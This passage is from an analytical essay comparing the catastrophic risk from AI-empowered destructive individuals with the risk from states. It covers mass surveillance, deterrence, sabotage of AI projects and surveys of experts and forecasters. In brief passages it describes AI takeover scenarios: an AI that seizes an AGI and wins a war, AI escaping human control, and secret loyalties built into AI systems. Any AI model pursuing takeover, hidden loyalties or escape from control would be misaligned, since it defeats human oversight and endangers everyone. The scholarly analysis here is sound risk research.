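Bostrom imagines a system of mass surveillance he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI examines the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, it alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. The tags blur intimate parts of the body, and other officers and programs watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculated that at $140 per person per year, monitoring all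 of humanity would cost less than 1 per cent of world output, and might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

Even a very accurate system would accuse many innocent people for each destructive actor, because destructive actors are so rare. If it wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag about 800,000 worldwide, or a hundred for each of the 8,000 people Bostrom guesses are undeterrable. Bostrom expects that the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for each genuine plotter once a few great cities had been destroyed, but hardly anyone would support it before such an attack.

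Governments would need years to build the surveillance system, but might have only days between the discovery of a dangerous technology and its first use. They could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but a later government could then switch it on to control its own people, a danger Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". A tyrant with such a system could find every opponent before they had met one another, and might never lose power.

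Bostrom suggests dividing control of a surveillance system, so that several independent bodies would have to agree before anyone could use it and each would see only the information it needed. He also thinks that building such a system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. But he does not claim that the benefits of total surveillance outweigh its dangers, and he admits that these limits might not last. A government that controls the police, the courts and the AI might find it easy to remove an inconvenient overseer.

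Surveillance might also fail at its purpose. Every country would need it, because a person in any country that refused could release a disease that spread to the rest. If Ćirković is right that oppression creates destructive people, a world of compulsory neck cameras would create more of them, perhaps including some of the officers who ran the system. Bostrom notes that strong control at home has not made governments more peaceful. The bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that could tax, conscript and persuade their people very effectively.

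Most of these objections are much weaker against narrower measures. Bostrom proposes background checks for staff in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers do not need their own machines. These measures would make several plausible attacks harder and few people would feel less free, though they would do nothing against a weapon made from glass and batteries.

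### A superintelligence as the guard

In 2018, Torres argued that ordinary governments could not contain large numbers of destructive actors, even with mass surveillance. The technologies that give individuals the power to destroy also weaken the state's ability to enforce the law, so a government could lose control just when it most needed it. Torres concluded that only a well-governed superintelligence could contain them. It could watch everyone at once, notice connections that officers would miss and respond before an attack was complete. It might also protect privacy better than human guards, if it told nobody what it saw.

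The first difficulty is that nobody knows how to build this guardian safely. Pilz and colleagues observe that AI is hard to use for defence if people cannot control it. The alignment trade-off applies here too. A guardian with aims of its own could be more dangerous than the people it watched, and one that obeyed its operators perfectly would give them the tyrannical powers that make Bostrom's panopticon frightening.

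Torres's guardian might also arrive too late. If narrower programs spread dangerous biological skills first, as Sotos expects, the guardian would be no help until it was built. Rushing to build it sooner would leave less time to make it safe. Humanity would also have to agree on who governs it. Governments that cannot agree on how many nuclear weapons to keep would have to trust one machine, or whoever ran it, with power over all of them.

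## Why threats of retaliation restrain states more than destructive actors

Deterrence tries to stop people from deciding to attack. Deterrence by denial convinces them that an attack would probably fail or take too many resources. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm something they value if they attack. The claim that destructive actors are more dangerous than states is mostly about punishment, because governments fear retaliation but a person who wants to die along with everyone else does not.

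### What a threat of punishment needs

A threat of punishment deters an attacker only if the government can find out who attacked it and can harm something the attacker values, and the attacker believes it would really do so. Trager and Zagorcheva (2006), in *Deterring Terrorism*, add that the attacker must expect better treatment for holding back. They see deterrence as a kind of bargain, in which both sides settle for a situation that each prefers to a fight. If the two sides want exactly opposite things, no such situation exists and deterrence is impossible.

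These conditions usually hold for governments. A government has a territory, so its enemies know where to strike back. Its leaders nearly always value their lives, their power and their country. They may doubt that an enemy would retaliate, since retaliating could bring further destruction on the enemy, but even a small chance of a nuclear attack is frightening. And if a government holds back, it can go on governing.

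For someone who wants to die with everyone else, every condition for deterrence fails. Investigators might eventually identify the attacker, but the attacker would be dead, and no investigators would remain if the plan had fully succeeded. The attacker may believe every threat and not care, because the government can only take away what the attacker already means to destroy. The government also has nothing to offer in return for restraint except the continued existence of the world, which the attacker wants to end.

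The threat of punishment may somewhat deter people who expect to survive, as Aum Shinrikyo's leaders did. But if the threat seems unavoidable, it can give them a reason to attack sooner, as the expected police raid did before the Tokyo attack.

### Fearon's argument

The political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI will probably make small groups more dangerous without freeing states from the fear of nuclear retaliation. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House published in September 2025. He means his argument to apply to everything from current AI to superintelligence, all of which he calls "AGI".

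Fearon begins with the fact that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares great-power war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, where size and strength matter most, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak country can outbid a strong one if it cares more about the outcome.

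To end nuclear deterrence between states, AI would have to let one state destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon thinks neither is likely.

A surprise attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right. An attacker with an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons would have only about a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. Nobody could test the whole operation beforehand, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate its chance of success.

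The defender could also respond by adding decoys, isolating its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, and making some decisions by coin toss, which an AI could not predict without detailed information about the toss. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move theirs to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, as Andrew Lim suggested to Fearon.

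Perfect missile defence would face similar problems, and a rival could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon concludes that a state with a large lead in AI could become very rich and still be unable to conquer a nuclear-armed enemy.

He expects AI's worst effects on security to come from "the democratization of WMDs and mass subversion". By subversion he means influence campaigns that spread distrust until a society can no longer act together, even to deal with AI. If AI let people everywhere make and release a deadly infectious disease, he thinks more than one of the world's eight billion people would obviously try. He worries slightly less about states using chemical or biological weapons, because states may fear retaliation in kind, can agree to arms control and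 would have trouble protecting their own populations.

Fearon calls this ranking a guess, and says he has no considered view on AI systems with aims of their own. He accepts that AI might make a first strike more likely to succeed against today's forces, and that the resulting arms race could itself be dangerous. He also has in mind ordinary terrorism, laboratory accidents and groups with unclear links to governments, so his argument is not specifically about people who want everyone dead.

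Fearon's argument is also about what AI would change. If AI greatly increased the danger from small groups and left the danger from states about the same, the danger from small groups would grow faster, but it would be larger only if the danger from states were fairly small to begin with. Fearon does not claim that it is. In his auction, states compete by risking nuclear war, and he says nobody can eliminate that risk.

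### Fear of falling behind

Even if Fearon is right about what AI can do, leaders might believe otherwise and act on it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, thinks an AI race could cause a war if it gave a leader a reason to attack and deterrence then failed. He considers the most relevant route to be preventive attack, in which a state tries to halt a rival's progress before falling too far behind. Leaders who believed a rival's AGI would threaten their country's survival might take great risks to stop it. Mueller compares this with Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation.

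In a case like that, the threat of retaliation is as strong as ever, but holding back has become frightening too. Mueller therefore considers reassurance as well as threats. For example, rivals might share some technology or its benefits so that the country that is behind has less reason to attack.

Mueller still expects deterrence to prevent most large wars. Wars between states have been rare, especially in the past eighty years, and leaders tend to avoid risks they recognise as large. He thinks limited attacks, such as sabotage or hacking, are harder to prevent because the attacker may hope to stay hidden. Such an attack could grow into a larger war.

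Miles Brundage, who also contributed a chapter, is more worried. The Cold War rivals had years to develop theories of deterrence and ways to communicate, but AI could change the military balance within weeks or months. If a state thought a rival was about to make its nuclear deterrent useless, he writes, the pressure to strike first could become overwhelming, even if its information was incomplete. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to one another too quickly for people to intervene. The threat of retaliation might not restrain such systems as it does people.

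Mueller assumes that wars do not start by accident and considers the historical evidence for this strong. But that evidence comes from a time when people made the decisions, so it is a poor guide to a crisis in which machines make them. Mueller thinks governments can avoid giving AI that much control, at least in the near term. If they can, the evidence remains relevant, but if competition forces them to automate, Brundage's fear is more plausible.

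### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leading AI powers already deter each other in a new way, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under it, a state that tries to use AI to dominate everyone else can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

Rivals would have a reason to sabotage a state's superintelligence project whether it went well or badly. If the state lost control of its AI, everyone might die, and if it kept control, it could impose its will on everyone else. Rivals might begin by spying and secretly interfering with the system's training. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and eventually a wider conflict. Burying the data centres would offer limited protection, because construction could take three to five times as long and insiders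 or hackers could still do damage.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that this threat would delay superintelligence and encourage states to accept inspections. They want governments to agree on what each stage of escalation means, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities. They note that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered a preventive attack to cripple China's nuclear programme.

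But this kind of deterrence could be less stable than the nuclear kind. A government can wait for a nuclear attack before it retaliates, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeded, and it might mistake an ordinary project for a bid to dominate the world. Mueller also points out that a state cannot fully protect its AI industry while leaving it vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals. Making the American industry vulnerable on purpose would be difficult anyway, because it is large and spread across several private companies.

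States might also gamble with everyone's lives without wanting anyone dead. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that it would ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control of their AI rather than lose to a rival. The threat of retaliation would barely restrain them if they expected defeat to be as bad as death.

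### When striking first pays

Bostrom uses a case he calls "safe first strike" to illustrate the Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack, which gave each a strong reason not to start a war. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, nuclear weapons were easier to destroy and missile launches were very hard to detect. The side that struck first might then have destroyed the other and survived almost unharmed. Each side might have attacked just because it feared the other was about to.

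Suppose, for illustration, that a leader counts peace as no loss, striking first as a loss of 10 and being struck first as a loss of 100. The leader then does better to attack whenever the chance of a rival's attack is above 10 per cent. If retaliation would raise the loss from striking first to 90, the leader does better to wait unless that chance is above 90 per cent. Because the rival makes the same calculation, each side has more reason to fear an attack when the other is afraid.

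Bostrom contrasts the danger of rivalry between states with the danger from individuals. If only one in a million people able to launch a mass-casualty attack would choose to, it would not be very alarming for a handful of people to have that ability. It becomes alarming when self-preservation or another ordinary motive favours an attack, because leaders who want to live then have a reason to strike first, and the rarity of people who want mass death offers no protection.

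Fearon thinks that AI is unlikely to make a first strike safe and that leaders would rarely consider one worth the risk. The strongest reply is that a leader could wrongly believe AI had made a first strike safe, and would then have the same incentive to strike as a leader who was right.

### Whether threats can stop terrorists

Trager and Zagorcheva argue that terrorists can be deterred, contrary to the common view that they are too irrational, too willing to die and too hard to find. They say terrorist groups usually choose methods that serve their aims, and that deterrence requires only that a group give some weight to gains and losses. A large attack also needs leaders, suppliers, financiers and other supporters, some of whom may be much less committed than the attacker. A financier, for example, might be willing to fund a suicide attack but not to risk prison. If a government is known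 for tracing such people after an attack, others may decide not to fund the next one.

Trager and Zagorcheva also think threats work better early in a plot. In their account, a person holds back when the risk of punishment outweighs the benefit of a successful attack multiplied by its chance of success. Suppose that chance is 2 per cent when planning begins and 50 per cent just before the attack. A threat one twenty-fifth as strong could then be enough at the beginning. Planning for the September 11 attacks began as early as 1996, so for years a threat might have discouraged someone involved.

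Even people who are willing to die may have political aims that a government can threaten. Trager and Zagorcheva describe how the American and Philippine governments accommodated some political goals of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel group in the southern Philippines, on the condition that it not cooperate with al-Qaeda. Trager and Zagorcheva think such pressure could even persuade the group to provide intelligence about people linked to al-Qaeda. Using force against every armed group would instead give those groups a reason to help each other.

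A government could not make this kind of bargain with someone who wants to kill everyone, because it could not accept any part of that aim. At best it might achieve what Trager and Zagorcheva call "temporary deterrence", where a group avoids smaller attacks while it prepares a larger one. The delay gives the police more time to find the group, but if AI is improving quickly, it also gives the group time to get a better system.

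Most of the people a destructive actor might depend on want to live. A criminal selling stolen access to an AI model has something to lose, and so does an employee who might leak its weights. Governments can threaten such people with prison and reward them for reporting a plot, so threats can still be of some use against destructive actors. Threats become less useful as AI replaces human helpers, because someone who needs no financier or technician has fewer accomplices for a government to frighten.

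Deterrence by denial, which means convincing attackers that they would fail, may be more promising, because people willing to die may still not want to die for nothing. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that denial can work against every kind of terrorist group. A negative utilitarian who would rather not attack than leave survivors might be especially easy to discourage. Aum, by contrast, kept trying after many failures.

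Mueller points out that denial also depends on attacks requiring substantial effort or money. If an attempt takes almost none of either, even a tiny chance of success may make it seem worth trying. AI could reduce the effort by doing much of the planning, so good defences might stop most attacks without discouraging anyone from trying. To deter attackers as well, governments would need to keep some necessary part of an attack difficult or expensive.

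### State sponsors and deniable groups

A government that fears retaliation might give a weapon to terrorists and hope that nobody traces it. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press studied how likely this is to work with nuclear weapons. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*, they used a database of more than 18,000 terrorist attacks between 1998 and 2008. Investigators had identified the culprits in about 75 per cent of the attacks that killed more than 100 people. For attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally, Lieber and Press put the figure at 97 per cent.

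The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* argues that once the terrorists behind a nuclear attack were identified, it would be easy to trace them to their sponsor, because few countries sponsor terrorism and few groups have more than one sponsor. Pakistan was the only sponsor the paper found that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. The paper concludes that giving terrorists a nuclear weapon would be "as suicidal as launching a nuclear strike directly".

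*Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007), however, supports better methods of tracing nuclear material but considers their value as a deterrent uncertain. Nuclear terrorism also remains a threat even if states are unlikely to hand over weapons, as the title of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) indicates. Terrorists who stole a weapon would not need any government's consent.

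Lieber and Press's findings are less reassuring when applied to AI. Few governments have nuclear material, but many people can have copies of the same AI model. Terrorists who want publicity often claim responsibility for their attacks, which probably makes them easier to identify. Someone who wants everyone dead has no need to claim responsibility. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to make some attacks harder to trace, and warn that this could lead to conflict between great powers.

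State sponsors still have good reason not to help with a very large attack. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that the victim's response will probably be proportional to the damage, so a government that gets away with supporting small attacks could not expect to get away with supporting a huge one. The threat of retaliation restrains a sponsor only if it understands what the group it supports wants. A government might give an AI system to a group it thought was fighting for territory, and discover too late that some members wanted to end the world.

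Governments can also act through hackers or militias whose links to them are unclear. Mueller thinks it may be very difficult to deter a state that expects to keep its role secret. He is somewhat reassured that attacks small enough to hide may also do limited damage. But a small, secret release of a contagious disease could spread around the world.

### Rulers with apocalyptic beliefs

A ruler who believed the world had to end could have both a state's weapons and a destructive actor's indifference to retaliation. Fearon notes that people have argued since the nuclear age began about how much to fear "crazy or highly risk-acceptant" leaders, but he does not settle the question. Hendrycks and colleagues say their form of deterrence requires keeping the most destabilising AI in the hands of rational actors. Such deterrence would therefore offer little protection against an apocalyptic ruler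 who already had that kind of AI.

Rulers who cannot be deterred are probably very rare. If one leader in a million were undeterrable (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of the nine nuclear-armed countries had such a leader would be about 1 in 110,000. Even if the rate were a thousand times higher, the chance would be only about 1 per cent. But leaders are not a random sample of humanity, and a ruler need not want everyone dead to be dangerous. Believing that God would protect the faithful, or preferring national ruin to defeat, might be enough.

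Rulers also depend on people who want to live. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of much of Germany's remaining infrastructure, but Albert Speer, his armaments minister, worked with others to obstruct the order. Trager and Zagorcheva's point about less committed supporters also applies here, since an enemy who cannot deter a ruler may still deter the generals.

AI could remove that protection. Fearon cites a warning by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar that a head of state might create an AI workforce loyal to one person, and possibly give it control of armies of robots and drones. An apocalyptic ruler with such an army would no longer need people who fear death to obey orders.

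## Weighing the two dangers, and how one feeds the other

Historically, states have been far more dangerous than terrorists. The death tolls below are rough, and historians still dispute several of them.

| Event | Who caused it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War | States | 70 to 85 million |
| Famine of China's Great Leap Forward | A state, through disastrous policy | 15 to 55 million |
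| First World War | States | 15 to 20 million |
| All terrorist attacks worldwide in 2014, an exceptionally bad year | Mostly insurgent groups | Fewer than 50,000 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Al-Qaeda | Nearly 3,000 |
| Aum Shinrikyo's two sarin attacks | An apocalyptic sect | 21 |

Terrorists killing at the rate of 2014 would need about 1,400 years to match the death toll of the Second World War. Even this comparison exaggerates how many people purely destructive actors have killed, because the deadliest groups in 2014, such as Islamic State and Boko Haram, wanted territory to rule. Of the killers in the table, only Aum was trying to bring about the end of the world.

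But the Second World War killed only 3 or 4 per cent of the people then alive, which is below Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold for the devastation of civilisation. The historical record is therefore good evidence of who has killed the most people so far, but much weaker evidence of who might kill billions.

### Why past death tolls may mislead

States could kill millions because they could organise people on a huge scale, with conscripts, railways, factories, tax collectors and clerks. Small groups had none of these. If AI lets a few people do without such an organisation, the low death tolls of past groups are a poor guide to future ones. But small groups would have to become enormously more deadly to kill millions. A group a hundred times as deadly as Aum was in Tokyo would kill 1,300 people, fewer than half as many as died on 11 September. A contagious disease is the main exception, because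 it can spread without further effort from the people who released it.

AI would strengthen states too, but the largest nuclear powers can already kill hundreds of millions of people. For them, AI matters most if it makes war more likely. Destructive actors already want to kill but lack the means, so the main danger is that AI could provide the means.

A short record can also fail to reveal a rare danger. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a billion people. There would be about a 92 per cent chance of seeing no such attack in eighty years, yet the expected number of deaths would be a million a year, at least twenty times the number terrorists caused in 2014. The same reasoning applies to nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the absence of a nuclear war has led governments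 to behave as if deterrence will work for ever, and that its eventual failure is a statistical near-certainty. That is true of any yearly risk that never falls towards zero, but the failure could come in twenty years or in two thousand.

The evidence about states is still much better. States have thousands of warheads, plans for using them and a history of crises in which they nearly used them. The evidence about destructive actors consists of a few people with a motive for mass destruction, one well-funded sect that failed, and predictions about what AI will make possible. Estimates of the danger from states therefore need less guesswork, though this doesn't prove that states are the larger danger.

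### What surveys and forecasts measure

In 2023, Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asking how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Seventy-three per cent of respondents thought the possibility of AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The same share said so about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

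The tie is less informative than it looks. "Dangerous groups" includes insurgents and ordinary terrorists as well as people who want everyone dead, and the question about rulers concerned oppression at home, not war between states. "Concern" also combines how likely something is with how bad it would be, and experts in AI are not necessarily experts on terrorism or dictatorship. Many respondents also worried about a danger outside this comparison, AI that seeks power for itself. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance of such AI emerging by 2043.

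In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked experts in biology and biosecurity, and forecasters with excellent records, to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems, and fell back to about 0.4 per cent if governments and companies also adopted strong safeguards. Over thirty years, a steady risk of 0.3 per cent a year gives about a 9 per cent chance of at least one such epidemic, and 1.5 per cent a year gives about a 36 per cent chance.

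These forecasts are good evidence that experts expect AI to make such epidemics more likely, but we can't infer much from them about destructive actors, because an epidemic counts as human-caused whether it comes from a cult, a government's weapons programme or a careless laboratory. The threshold is also low for this purpose, since the devastation Bostrom describes would take about 12,000 times as many deaths.

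The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known estimates of the risk of the largest catastrophes in *The Precipice* (2020), well before today's AI systems existed. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. An existential catastrophe, as he defines it, destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or otherwise. These were his personal judgements, and they don't directly compare the danger from cults with the danger from governments, because either could cause an engineered pandemic. Ord also thought that a war between great powers would raise other risks, for example by encouraging states to develop new weapons.

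Ord's figures show how much the ranking depends on the size of the catastrophe. His estimate for nuclear war is low largely because he expects people to survive one and rebuild. It would be much higher if the question were about a billion deaths. A person could consistently believe that states are more likely to kill a billion people and that destructive actors are more likely to kill everyone.

None of these studies separates people who want mass death from others who might cause it. Anyone who cites them to argue that destructive actors are more or less dangerous than states has to assume how much of the risk comes from each.

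### The case for fearing war more

*Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, ranks war as the biggest threat from AI misuse. It covers only catastrophes that result from human decisions, not takeovers by AI. Martin ranks war first because new technologies have often proved destructive through war, the damage could be very great, and some of the AI technologies that might start a war seem feasible soon. He imagines a "60-Second War", in which rivalry over Taiwan and AGI leads to an arms race in drones, biological weapons and new nuclear arms, and then to a Chinese invasion.

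Martin's ratings for his three main categories of misuse are:

| Category | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| War | Moderate | High |
| Permanent worldwide totalitarianism | Low | Moderate to high |
| Decay of society | High | Moderate to low |

Terrorists belong to the third category, along with mass unemployment, misinformation and failing infrastructure. Most of these have no obvious route to an existential catastrophe, which explains the low severity rating, but Martin makes an exception for the spread of dangerous weapons. His report therefore ranks war above a mix of social problems and doesn't directly compare war with destructive actors. He also considers biological weapons and cyberattacks uniquely worrying in the near term, partly because AI lowers the barriers to both, and lower barriers help small groups more than states.

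His method is also informal. He scores scenarios from 1 to 10 and says that the scores rest on "our initial intuition and judgement". He started from a 2019 survey in which researchers divided the probability of an AI catastrophe among several scenarios. War, misuse and "other" together received about 40 per cent, and "other" alone received 20 per cent, which leaves roughly 20 per cent for war and misuse combined. The researchers' median confidence in their answers was 2 out of 7, so small differences between their estimates deserve little weight.

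### The case for fearing ambitious people more

A small group is probably much more likely to use AI to seize power than to cause extinction, because many people want power and very few want everyone dead. Someone planning a coup can also offer supporters money, office and protection, while someone planning extinction has no such rewards to offer. Political scientists have counted more than 450 attempted coups since 1950, and about half succeeded.

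The people best placed to seize power, such as a president, a general or the head of an AI company, might already control an AI system that a cult would have to steal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, whose warning about AI workforces Fearon cites, also worry that someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that a government or army later comes to depend on. Rendall and colleagues point out that if only the United States had superintelligence, this could empower a dictator there.

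Martin gives totalitarianism a low plausibility because totalitarian states are rare. But his category is a regime that rules most of humanity and can never be overthrown, which is far harder to achieve than a coup in one country. A would-be world ruler would have to defeat or frighten several nuclear-armed governments, and the attempt might cause the war that Martin ranks first.

Whether this makes ambitious people the greater danger depends on how one weighs deaths against tyranny. A ruler needs subjects, so a successful coup might kill few people. If only deaths matter, a coup is the greater danger only if its much higher probability outweighs its much lower death toll. Someone who thinks permanent worldwide tyranny would be nearly as bad as extinction will worry more about the ambitious, because there are so many more of them. Either way, one can fear that AI will give small groups enormous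 power without assuming that those groups want to destroy anything.

### Catastrophes with several culprits

Most imagined catastrophes involve more than one kind of actor, although the comparison so far has treated each as the work of only one. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) divide possible omnicides by who, if anyone, intends to kill. They write a short story for each of the five possibilities, and in every story other actors help cause the disaster.

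| Who intends to kill | What happens | Who else contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over the economy and politics, farming becomes unprofitable, and people starve | Consumers, companies and governments that give robots rights |
| States | Automated drone fleets answer each border violation with a larger one | Leaders who tighten the rules to look tough |
| An institution | A robotics company at war with governments releases a disease after vaccinating its staff | A foreign government that spied on another company, and the governments that attacked such companies |
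| Individuals | Extremists rehearse an attack in a simulated world until it works, then carry it out | Firms that sell the simulators, and an online audience that rewards imaginary atrocities |
| An AI | A social media system obtains a copy of an AGI, wins a war and later uses humans as raw material | A bribed employee, and the people who fight on the AI's side |

Only the fourth story requires people who want humanity dead. The robotics company in the third story wants its own staff to live and hopes to use its vaccine to bargain. Critch and Tsimerman still count that story as intentional because they borrow a principle from homicide law that if someone means to kill a few people and kills nearly everyone, all the deaths count as intended. By this standard, governments could commit omnicide even if they only wanted to win.

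Critch and Tsimerman don't estimate how likely any of the stories is. The fourth story also assumes that one of the main obstacles to such an attack is absent. Rehearsing an attack in a simulation can remove mistakes only if the simulation is accurate, and a simulation of a disease or a police force can't be more accurate than the measurements it is based on. The story is more useful on motive, because it includes people who would kill everyone as the ultimate expression of power and suggests that such wishes could become more common if people got used to acting them out.

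Their way of sorting catastrophes can also make totals misleading. To avoid counting an event twice, they put it in the first category that fits, and states come before individuals. If a cult tricked two governments into a nuclear war, the governments would intend to kill, so the war would go under states. Such a tally could show that states cause most catastrophes even if destructive actors had deliberately started some of them.

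### How rivalry helps destructive actors

Competition between states can also make misuse easier. Rendall and colleagues name three risks of a race to superintelligence: losing the race, starting a war and losing control of the AI. They expect a race to leave less time for safety research, discourage rivals from sharing what they learn and tempt programmers to loosen restraints. If developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one determines the risk for everybody, so harm can occur even when others are careful. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

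Rendall and colleagues cite Brundage for a similar argument about competition. Their paper is mainly about AI escaping human control, but much of the reasoning also applies to misuse. A company that spends six months vetting its staff and isolating its computers falls six months behind a rival that doesn't. A company already behind can win users by publishing its model weights for free. Skipping the security work or releasing the weights may make commercial or national sense, and either could put a more capable system within a cult's reach.

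In the five-link chain used earlier, a thousand actors with every link at 1 in 10 gave a thirty-year risk of 26 per cent. If a race doubled both the chance that an actor could obtain a capable system and the chance of getting it to obey, the risk would rise to 70 per cent with the same number of actors. These figures are still invented, but they show that some of the apparent danger from individuals could really be a result of how states behave.

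Rivalry doesn't always spread technology, however. The nuclear arms race led to extreme secrecy, and a government that saw superintelligence as a weapon would probably ban its publication. Rendall and colleagues have not yet seen that level of secrecy in AI. They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, and cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that people in the United States created most of that story. If they are right, the present competition is mostly commercial, which makes it more likely than a military race to put powerful models in everyone's hands. A military race might keep those models from cults but make war more likely.

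Export controls involve a similar trade-off. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Later that week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of the chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If China catches up, there will be two independent suppliers of the best chips, and controls meant to keep those chips from terrorists will work only if both suppliers enforce them.

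Fear of destructive actors can in turn make states more dangerous, because surveillance built to stop terrorists could later serve a tyrant, a danger Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". Martin adds that measures against terrorists can conflict with measures against tyranny, so a government that reduces one danger might increase the other.

### An attack blamed on the wrong country

The plots to provoke a war that Kallenborn and Ackerman describe also link the two dangers. Chan shares their worry about attacks disguised as the work of another country. AI may make governments more willing to believe such a deception. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders in a future crisis to face huge amounts of AI-generated data and have very little time, while third parties spread false information. They add that hackers might secretly disable some of a country's defences, leading it to enter a war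 its leaders wrongly expect to win.

The outbreak of the First World War is a partial precedent. In June 1914 a small group of young conspirators killed the heir to the Austrian throne in Sarajevo, and within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. The conspirators wanted to free the South Slavs from Austrian rule, not to destroy Europe, and Austria rightly suspected that some Serbian officers had helped them. But the case shows that a few people with pistols and bombs can set off a war between states. The states still matter more than the attackers, because assassins had killed several other heads of state and royals in the previous twenty years without causing a world war.

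Suppose a staged attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war in normal times and a 1 in 20 chance during a crisis, and that the two rivals are in a crisis 5 per cent of the time. An attacker who struck at random would have about a 1 in 290 chance of starting a war, while one who waited for a crisis would have a 1 in 20 chance. Governments that avoided such crises, or gave themselves more time to investigate during them, could remove most of this danger even if they caught no attackers.

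### Whether rivals can cooperate against a common enemy

If destructive actors threaten everyone, the United States and China have a reason to work together against them. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. Chan's essay and the replies to it came out of that dialogue. Chan proposes three forms of cooperation. The countries could agree on safeguards for AI models, so that a terrorist refused by an American model could not turn to a Chinese one. They could share information about people who have tried to misuse AI. They could set up hotlines, so that each could quickly ask whether the other was behind an attack.

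Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese participants who replied to Chan, says this might be easier than ordinary arms control because the two countries would only have to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from third parties, not limit their own AI. Qi Haotian recommends starting with small, specific projects, such as similar safeguards for chemical and biological questions, because each success would make the next step easier to trust.

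Zheng nevertheless doubts that two countries are enough. Efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading relied on controlling rare materials, on making governments responsible for the companies and people within their borders, and on general agreement that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Controlling materials works much less well for software. He wants any agreement between the two countries to grow into a wider one through the United Nations. O'Hanlon raises a more basic doubt about whether governments using AI against each other can properly cooperate on its safety.

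Official talks have moved faster than the sceptics might have expected, though from a low starting point. The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, without substantive results, and later that year their presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The proposal left out controls on chip exports. Before the summit that followed, Bessent said the two sides had discussed risks including uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026).

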